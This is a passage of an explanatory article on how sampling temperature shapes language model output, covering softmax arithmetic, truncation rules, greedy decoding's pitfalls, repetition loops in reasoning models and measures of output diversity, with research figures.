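# Sampling temperature, output diversity and the measurement of language model capability

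## How temperature changes the way a language model picks its words

Sampling temperature is a number that sets how random a language model's output is. Most software for running these models offers it as a setting, usually from 0 to 1 or 2. At the bottom of this range, the model tends to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question, and its answers vary more as the temperature rises. The setting matters for measurement because people who test language models have often fixed it at 0, and there is an ongoing dispute over whether those scores understate what the models can do. Much of that dispute depends on what temperature controls, which is less than people commonly assume.

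### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary usually contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and whatever it has already written, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them has no effect.

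A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, which makes them sum to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. The model determines the lengths of the pieces, and a random number unrelated to language determines where the dart lands.

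Temperature, written T, enters just before the softmax. The software divides every logit by T, so that the probability of token i, with logit zᵢ, becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 |
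| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

At T=1, the model's probabilities are unaltered. If one token is about 2.7 times as likely as another at T=1, it is about 7.4 times as likely at T=0.5, because halving the temperature squares the ratio between their probabilities. Changing the temperature changes the size of this ratio but never which token is more likely.

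As T rises without limit, the logits divided by T shrink towards 0 and every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely, so the output turns to noise. As T falls towards 0, all the probability collects on the token with the highest logit. Setting T=0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so an interface set to 0 skips random sampling and picks the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

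Between these extremes, the probabilities change smoothly with temperature. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof that entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, never falls when the temperature rises. It also cites an older result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one that temperature produces is the closest to the model's original, using the usual measure of distance between distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is a good reason to use temperature to make a single choice more or less random while otherwise staying as faithful to the model as possible.

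### Where the name comes from

The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics. In the Boltzmann distribution, the probability that a particle in contact with a heat bath at temperature T is in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E / T). When the bath is cold, the particle is nearly always in its lowest-energy state, and when it is hot, the particle moves among all its states. The softmax with temperature is the same formula, with a token's energy equal to minus its logit.

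Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, brought the formula into neural networks. Each unit in their network was either on or off, and the network's energy measured how badly a pattern of units violated a set of constraints. A rule that always switches a unit to the state with lower energy can get stuck in a pattern that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. They therefore let units occasionally switch to the state with higher energy. A unit turned on with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE / T)), where ΔE is how much turning it on would lower the energy and T is "a parameter that acts like temperature". The softmax reduces to this expression when the vocabulary has two tokens. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, cite the 1985 paper when they introduce the formula for language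 models.

The rescaling was in use before it got its name. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a set of forecasts was overconfident. They count a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy among its early uses in neural language models.

Ackley and colleagues' 1985 network revisited its units repeatedly until it reached equilibrium, when the probabilities of whole patterns followed the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T. A language model, by contrast, picks the word at each position only once, from left to right.

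### Cutting off the tail

At any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary has some chance of being picked, including tens of thousands that would make no sense in the next position. Aboulalaâ supposes that these tokens together carry 3% of the probability at each step. If so, a model writing a 500-token answer is almost certain to pick at least one of them, and it then has to continue from that token.

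Most systems combine temperature with truncation, which discards improbable tokens before sampling and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's.

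Sampling software conventionally applies temperature before truncation, so the two settings interact. In the three-token example, top-p with p=0.9 discards the third token at T=1, because the first two have a combined probability of 0.91. At T=2 their combined probability is only 0.81, so the third token is kept. A report that gives an experiment's temperature but not its truncation rule therefore doesn't fully describe how the text was generated. The omission doesn't matter under greedy decoding, because all of these rules keep the most probable token.

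### One step at a time

Temperature is applied to one token at a time, while the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that a low temperature does not necessarily steer the model towards whole answers that it considers probable, and calls the belief that it does a common misconception.

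Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each answer that starts with A has probability 0.06. After B one continuation has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, so the two answers that start with B have probabilities 0.36 and 0.04. Greedy decoding takes A, the more probable first token, and then one of the ten tied continuations. Its answer has probability 0.06, one sixth that of the most probable answer, which starts with B.

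Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. Ten possible answers start with A, each with probability 0.06, and two start with B, with probabilities 0.36 and 0.04. Sampling at T=0.5 squares each token's probability and divides by the sum of the squares, which raises the probability of starting with A from 0.6 to 0.69. Sequence-level sharpening squares the probabilities of whole answers instead. The answers starting with A then have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and those starting with B have 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131, so 78% of sampled answers start with B.

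| Procedure | Starts with A | Gives the most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, T=1 | 60% | 36% |
| Token-level temperature, T=0.5 | 69% | 30% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | never |
| Sequence-level sharpening, T=0.5 | 22% | 78% |

In this example, cooling the model makes its single most probable answer rarer, and at T=0 that answer disappears.

Karan and Du trace the difference between token-level temperature and sequence-level sharpening to the order of two operations. Token-level temperature weighs a first token by adding up the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it and then raising the sum to a power. Sequence-level sharpening raises each answer's probability to the power before adding, which favours a token that leads to a few probable answers over one that leads to many improbable ones. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling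 when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, express the same relation as a correction, in which the token-level weight is multiplied by a lookahead factor to give the sequence-level weight. The lookahead factor is the sum of the sharpened probabilities of everything that could follow the token. In the example, the token-level weights are 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. The lookahead factors are 0.1 for A, where probability is spread over many continuations, and 0.82 for B, where it is concentrated mostly on one, so B has the larger sequence-level weight.

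Papers use different terms to distinguish applying temperature to each token from applying it to whole sequences. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the ordinary per-token method myopic. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) contrasts local transformation with global reweighting, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) refers to local and global annealing.

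Almost everyone uses token-level temperature, the myopic version, because exact sequence-level sharpening is impractical. It would require a sum over all possible answers, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, whereas token-level temperature adds one pass over the vocabulary at each step. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that even finding the single most probable answer is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Beam search partly addresses this by extending several of the most probable partial answers at once. With two of them it would find the answer of probability 0.36 in the example, but it offers no guarantee on longer texts.

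The rule that a higher temperature means more varied text is a theorem only for single tokens. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model with two tokens, each either 0 or 1, in which lowering the temperature can make the whole output more random. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second is close to a coin flip, and if it is 0, the second is almost certainly 0 as well. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, and so makes the coin flip more likely. With their numbers, the entropy of the pair works out about 2% higher at T=0.1 than at T=0.5. This is a small effect in a toy model, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real language models.

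### Probable answers and good answers

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, so methods that search for it might give better results. Karan and Du built a sampler that does this by revisiting its earlier choices, as the 1985 network did. It adds a stretch of text, picks a random position in the answer so far, and rewrites everything from there on. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on how its sharpened probability compares with the old version's. The sampler repeats the rewriting and comparison several times before adding the next stretch.

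On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the small open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling at T=1, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling, and 74.8% with the paper's sampler. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the corresponding figures for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct were 21.3%, 58.5% and 73.2%. Low temperature alone accounted for much of the improvement over T=1, and it requires no extra computation. The paper's sampler solved more problems, but on MATH500 it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as a normal run.

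Talwar and colleagues doubt that sequence-level sharpening explains the further gain. They show that Karan and Du's sampler, at the sharpening strength normally used, accepts a rewrite almost purely because it is more probable. The sampler is therefore a hill climber and does not reproduce the sharpened distribution it is meant to sample from. A later method, Power-SMC, carries 64 partial answers in parallel, but within 64 tokens only about 8 of them still have meaningful weight. A much cruder procedure, which periodically keeps the most probable partial answers and copies them, scored within a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for all three models they tested.

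They then fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution directly, so that results no longer depended on the quality of the sampler. Compared with low-temperature sampling, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained two points on MATH500 and none on GPQA Diamond. The procedure failed with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and the model produced answers that were far too short.

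That failure occurs because each further token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number no greater than 1. This favours short answers over long ones, and a correct solution to a mathematics problem is seldom short. Instruction training seems to protect a model by making it keep more firmly to certain answer lengths. The percentages come from small models that are old by the standards of 2026 and may not hold for larger ones, but the bias towards short answers follows from multiplying the probabilities.

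Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to make the more general point that the most probable sequence can be atypical. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence comes up about once in 38,000 tries, while an ordinary run has around ten tails. The most probable text a model could write is atypical in the same way, often bland and sometimes stuck in a loop, so it need not be the model's best answer. A greedy answer also need not be the most probable one.

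### Benchmarks and the appeal of temperature 0

MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (called items) with a rule for marking the answers and a way of turning the marks into a score. The score is most often the percentage of items the model gets right. Marking methods include comparing an answer with a stored solution, running a program against unit tests, and having a second model grade the answer. Because the items and the marking stay the same, the scores of different models can be compared.

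*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed by nine countries and the European Union, lists comparability and cost control among its principles for designing a test. Temperature 0 appears to serve both. It requires only one answer per item, while a sampled score usually requires several. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, uses only temperature 0 for its translation task because adding three runs at each model's default temperature would have roughly quadrupled the cost. Each item in that task requires a translation, a translation back into the original language and three judgements by a grading model.

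The other attraction of greedy decoding is repeatability. Because it doesn't choose words at random, a second run should give the same score as the first, and anyone else should be able to check it. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle individual characters, sets the temperature to 0 for this reason, but it promises identical outputs only "for a given backend version", meaning one version of the software that runs the model. This caution is justified because greedy decoding removes only the deliberate randomness, and some unintended randomness remains.

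*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) offers a third reason. It argues that because its task has exactly one correct answer, sampling would add variance to the measurement without adding information. This is persuasive if the aim is to compare models under identical conditions, but weaker if the aim is to find out what a model can do. In the two-token example, if the correct answer is the one with probability 0.36, greedy decoding gets the item wrong every time, although the model would get it right in more than a third of ordinary samples. If the correct answer is instead the one under A that greedy decoding picks, the item counts as solved, although sampling at T=1 would produce that answer only 6% of the time. The Network's guidance makes a similar distinction, recommending constant settings for testing the effect of a prompt but allowing them to vary when the goal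 is to bring out a model's best performance.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* catalogues 205 models, 33 of which do not let the tester control temperature. These include OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward, which either reject the setting or accept but ignore it. One response from one of these models is a random draw under settings the provider chose, so a single wrong answer may reflect a fixed weakness or bad luck.

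## Why low temperature makes a single answer repeat itself

A language model running at a low temperature sometimes repeats the same sentence within one answer, often until it reaches the length limit. This behaviour, known as looping, predates chatbots. An answer that loops before it gives a result counts as wrong, so looping is one way a low temperature could reduce a benchmark score. Researchers first attributed looping to the decoding method. More recent studies attribute much of it to what models fail to learn in training, which a low temperature then exposes.

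### Loops in GPT-2

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages and used different decoding methods to generate sets of 5,000 continuations, each up to 200 tokens long. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

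| Source of the text | Repetitive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| T=0.7 with top-k 40 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| T=0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| T=1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability a model gives each token of a text. GPT-2 gave tokens in text it had generated greedily a typical probability of about 67%, compared with about 8% for tokens in human text.

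The model assigns human text a far lower probability than the loops that beam search finds, so poor searching does not explain why greedy decoding and beam search loop. A better search would not find good text with an even higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues observed that human writing rarely stays predictable for many words in a row, and conjectured that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore thought that larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to solve the problem.

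Sampling at T=1 hardly ever looped, but its text was less probable than human text and often incoherent, because nothing cut off the tail of improbable tokens. The paper proposed top-p sampling to fix both the looping and the incoherence.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even ones made of random words.

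Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* and named it self-reinforcement. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one up to 100 times in the input to a model about the size of GPT-2 Large, and recorded the probability of each token at every repetition. After a single repetition, more than 90% of token probabilities were higher than the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

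Only 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training corpus directly repeated the one before, so it can't have learned this from looping text. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut. Names and set phrases often recur in ordinary writing, so after "I love oranges. I love", copying the word that followed "I love" the first time is an easy and often correct guess. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, likewise found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and looping in output. Looping fell sharply when they reduced the models' attention to repeated words during training.

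Greedy decoding is prone to self-reinforcement because it writes sentences to which the model assigns high probability, and those reinforce fastest. It also has to choose the repeat once that becomes the most probable continuation.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can still leave a repetition loop. Under plain sampling at any temperature above zero, the model can always leave, though it may take a while. If it completes one more copy of the repeated sentence with a probability of 0.99, it writes 99 further copies on average before it breaks off. Under greedy decoding, a position is locked, meaning that the loop must continue there, as soon as the repeated token is more probable than any other token.

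Truncation can also lock a model into a loop. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 discards every alternative once the repeated token has a probability of 0.9 or more. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before truncating, a probability of 0.823 is enough, because the lower temperature raises it to 0.9. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, repeating passages up to 200 times. Between 71% and 100% of the passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions with top-p at 0.9, compared with none under plain sampling.

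### Looping fades and returns

Looping became less severe as models grew and companies trained them on better examples of following instructions. It came back with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their training text is full of passages that restate, reconsider or restart earlier reasoning, all of which lead back to something already written.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models on 700 tasks they designed to provoke loops, such as working out square roots to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At T=0.6, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell into repeating sentences on 37% of the tasks. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size never did. The two repeated strings of digits about equally often, on 19% and 18%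 of the tasks, so the return of looping in reasoning models is limited to sentences.

Loops were much rarer on ordinary benchmarks. None of the open models in the comparison looped on more than 10% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. Two leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on none of these problems at their default settings, and on 5% to 7% of the tasks built to provoke loops.

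### How often reasoning models loop

The most detailed study of temperature and looping is *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025). They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Most of the models were made by distillation, in which a student model trains on text written by a teacher model, usually a larger one.

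Each model wrote 20 answers to every problem at each of six temperatures: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Answers could be up to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers kept each model's default truncation settings and added no penalty for repetition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, at least 20 times.

All nine models looped at T=0, and looping fell as the temperature rose until it had largely disappeared. The rates under greedy decoding varied enormously:

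| Model | Parameters | Looping answers at T=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 (student of QwQ-32B) | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 (student of QwQ-32B) | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 32 billion | 4% |
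| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

The measured rate of looping depends somewhat on how a loop is defined. Requiring 60 occurrences instead of 20 barely changes the figure for the smallest Qwen model but cuts the figure for the largest from 37% to 22%. A much looser definition, a 10-gram occurring 10 times, would raise the figure for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%. When the researchers read the answers that counted as loops only under the looser definition, nearly all were harmless, such as a long formula the model had to write out many times.

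Models generally looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at T=0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its greedy answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models were the exception, looping more often on problems they could solve. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating lines that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

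OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion parameters looped more than seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B, on the same problems and at the same temperature. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped as often as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that looping comes largely from errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the model learns.

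The evidence on size is more mixed. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping, but *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, discussed below, found that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues used tasks in which loops are harder to escape, a temperature of 0.6 and a mild penalty on repetition, so their results may differ from those on AIME. Their figures also vary by model family. Total looping fell from 62% in the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model to 50% in the 32-billion one, but stayed around 30% for Qwen3 models from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

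### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways that errors in learning can lead to loops. One occurs when the step that would make progress is hard to learn and a step that repeats earlier work is easy.

Suppose that at a certain kind of point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. Restating a fact is easy to imitate. The correct step is one of five, each correct equally often, and the student can't tell which one is correct for a given problem.

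Training rewards the student for giving high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. Since the student can't distinguish the problems, it does best by matching the overall frequencies. The teacher restates a fact 30% of the time, so the student gives that step a probability of 0.3. Each of the five steps occurs 0.7 / 5 = 14% of the time, so each gets 0.14. Pipis and colleagues prove that, in general, if the teacher takes the easy step with probability p and the student confuses n hard ones, the best such student gives p to the easy step and (1 − p) / n to each hard one.

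Greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would always make progress, because 0.7 is more than 0.3. With the student's probabilities, 0.3 is more than 0.14, so greedy decoding restates the fact each time it reaches the same kind of point and never makes progress. When p is 0.3, confusing three steps is enough to cause this, since 0.7 / 3 is about 0.23, which is still less than 0.3.

Applying the temperature formula to the student's six options shows what heat can and can't do here:

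| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes the correct step | Average restatements before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never moves on |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

A modest temperature is enough to end the loop. But the student assigns equal probability to the five steps that leave it, and only one of them is correct, so four out of five exits are wrong at any temperature. Even at an unlimited temperature, the correct step would have a probability of only 1/6, far below the teacher's 0.7.

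Pipis and colleagues tested whether a real network behaves like this by training a small one, with about 85 million parameters, to navigate a simple maze. The start point leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which leads to the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. It is hard to learn which path to take at the hub but easy to learn to jump back.

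Under greedy decoding the network mostly shuttled between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, while guessing a path would have succeeded in 20%. At higher temperatures the loops shrank, but accuracy rose only to about the level of guessing. When the paths were short enough for the network to learn which one was right, it hardly looped even at T=0. (These figures are from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the maze networks after a reader found an error in their training, which hadn't affected the AIME results.)

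An answer by the smaller OpenThinker3 model shows something similar on a real problem. The task was to pair up twelve letters at random, sort each pair into a two-letter "word", and find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the answer off where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from this model (the student) and its teacher. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation contained a useful insight. At T=0.7, 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's did. At T=1, the counts were 8 and 32. Raising the temperature helped the student, but it still produced useful insights far less often than the teacher, which was better at finding the next step.

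### The same mistake at every return

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. Pipis and colleagues changed the maze so that each training walk took a random path from the hub, followed it to its end, and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each of the five paths a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, with errors of around 0.05 either way.

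Such small errors do harm mainly because they recur. If they changed from one visit to the next, a different path would come out on top each time. But on 80% of returns to the hub, the network ranked the same path highest as on the visit before. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked path, however small its lead, so the network went down the same dead end over and over. On average it visited its most-used path nearly 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of mazes.

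Self-reinforcement could explain part of this preference, since the network's past choices are in its input text. But the second most probable path also stayed the same on 60% of returns, even though greedy decoding never takes it. The preference therefore comes at least partly from what the network has learned.

Pipis and colleagues saw this pattern when the smaller OpenThinker3 model tried to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake about the sum of the digits, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. Given the answer up to the first contradiction, the teacher model found the error immediately in all five of its greedy continuations.

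The maze experiments also hint at how a loop becomes permanent. The researchers mixed endlessly looping walks into the first maze's training data, at a rate of one in every thousand. This barely changed the network's behaviour early in a walk, but once the network had looped for a while, the probability of looping again climbed towards 1. Real training data contains some text that repeats itself many times, which may be one source of self-reinforcement in real models.

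### Is temperature the cause?

Only the temperature changed between sets of answers in the AIME experiment, so lowering it clearly increases looping for a given model. But a low temperature isn't enough on its own to produce a loop. QwQ-32B looped in only 4% of its greedy answers. In the second maze, when the training walks slightly favoured paths they hadn't yet tried, the model never looped under greedy decoding and its accuracy reached 100%.

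Loops also occur without a low temperature. Duan and colleagues found that higher temperatures made loops less frequent, but loops of digits persisted at T=1. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that in a substantial share of failed answers to AIME 2025 problems, the model went back to a line of reasoning it had already ruled out. This happened under both top-p sampling and greedy decoding.

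Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because the errors in learning remain and the model takes a longer route to its answer. In a version of the first maze where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network at T=1 reached the goal 72% of the time and took 67 steps on average, while its teacher nearly always succeeded and took 25. On AIME, the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B at temperatures where looping had almost disappeared. Raising the temperature does fix the problem when a model is nearly right and is stuck only because it slightly prefers one choice. In the second maze, where the errors were small, the network at T=1 solved about 99% of mazes in the same number of steps as its teacher.

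The long answers may also contain loops that the 30-gram count misses. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models repeat ideas before they repeat exact wording, restating the same doubts in new sentences that often begin with "But" or "Wait". Their detector could typically flag a loop more than 40 sentences before the wording began to repeat. A higher temperature makes an exact repeat of 30 tokens less likely even if the model is still reconsidering the same idea, so the fall in measured looping probably overstates the improvement in reasoning.

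Loops can be stopped without changing the temperature. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that used greedy decoding to explain the code of financial software. In 75% to 80% of runs it repeated itself until it reached the token limit, and jobs that should have taken 28 minutes took between 40 and 160. Beam search with five beams, still at T=0, removed the problem if the software stopped as soon as it had five complete answers. Without that rule, 60% of runs still repeated. Fine-tuning the model to prefer answers without repetition also worked.

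This success seems at odds with the loops that beam search produced in GPT-2. The difference is probably that code explanations, unlike open-ended stories, have a natural place to stop. Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams reduced repetition in GPT-2 largely because they made its texts shorter.

### Temperatures near 2

If raising the temperature somewhat reduces repetition, raising it a lot might eliminate it. Wu (2025) tested this in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, while studying a method for making models think longer, in which the tester adds the word "Wait" when a model is about to finish and has it continue. Wu added "Wait" twice per problem with four models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Often the model wrote that it would check its work and then repeated its previous response word for word.

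Wu ran the models first at T=0.7 and then at T=2, or at T=1.99 where the interface required a value below 2. The table gives the share of responses to the second "Wait" that exactly copied the response to the first, and the accuracy of the models' initial answers.

| Model | Exact copies, T=0.7 | Exact copies, T near 2 | Accuracy, T=0.7 | Accuracy, T near 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% | 3.3% | 28.3% | 20.0% |
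| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% | 46.7% | 77.8% | 73.4% |

Copying fell in all four models, and accuracy collapsed in the two instruction-tuned Qwen models. The distilled reasoning model lost little accuracy, about one problem per run, but it still copied itself nearly half the time. Much of the new variety was only in the wording. DeepSeek-V3 almost stopped repeating its responses word for word, yet its final answer after the second "Wait" was the same as after the first in 80% of cases.

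These measurements are rough. They come from two or three runs of 30 problems, and Wu discarded one run of DeepSeek-V3 at each temperature because the output was nonsense. They also cover the copying of whole responses, which is not quite the same as a loop inside a chain of thought.

The loss of accuracy may come from truncation rules that keep too many tokens at high temperature, rather than from high temperature itself. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens each rule keeps. When temperature was applied before truncation, as is usual, top-p at 0.9 typically kept 2 tokens at T=1 and about 90,000 at T=2. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature scales the logit gaps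 and the standard deviation equally.

At T=2, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model working as a coding agent fixed 51 of 100 software issues with top-nσ and none with top-p. In another test, the researchers used min-p and two similar rules to select candidate tokens at T=1 and applied the temperature only afterwards. Text quality then held up even at T=3.

However, top-nσ typically let through only one token in these experiments, so the temperature made no difference at most steps. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to keep writing for 16,000 tokens, the quality of text sampled with top-nσ fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 at both T=1 and T=2. By Chen and Wang's analysis, a position in a loop is locked whenever the repeated token is the only candidate left. The truncation that keeps out nonsense at high temperatures can therefore also prevent the model from leaving a loop.

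## How much temperature varies the answers to the same question

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt several times. It is distinct from looping, which is repetition within one answer, and a model that never loops can still tell much the same story on every run. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer every time unless small nondeterministic effects in the software change it. Raising the temperature adds variety, but how much depends on what counts as a difference and on how the model was trained.

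### Measuring the difference between answers

Suppose someone asks a model three times how to spend a free afternoon, and it answers "Walk by the river", "Stroll beside the water" and "Paint by the river".

Lexical diversity is variation in wording. A common measure, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of sequences. "Walk by the river" and "Paint by the river" each contain three two-word sequences. They share "by the" and "the river", so four of the six sequences are distinct.

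Semantic diversity measures how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 for the same direction and around 1 for unrelated texts. The diversity of a set is the average distance over all pairs. If the three pairs of answers here are 0.04, 0.40 and 0.36 apart, the set scores about 0.27.

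Functional diversity is the number of groups left after sorting equivalent answers together. Walking and strolling are the same suggestion, so the three answers form two groups.

| Pair of answers | Distinct two-word runs | Semantic distance (assumed) | Different suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk by the river", "Stroll beside the water" | 6 of 6 | 0.04 | 1 |
| "Walk by the river", "Paint by the river" | 4 of 6 | 0.40 | 2 |

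The lexical measure ranks the pairs in the opposite order from the other two. The same can happen with code. If seven of ten sorting programs use quicksort and three use mergesort, the ten programs contain two algorithms, however much their variable names and comments vary.

None of these measures is fully reliable. The distinct n-grams score also falls when a single answer repeats itself, so a low score can reflect repetition within an answer or similarity between answers. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* that embeddings often miss a word like "not". They can therefore place a sentence close to its negation. Measuring functional diversity requires deciding which answers are equivalent, and in most experiments another model decides.

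### What a higher temperature achieves

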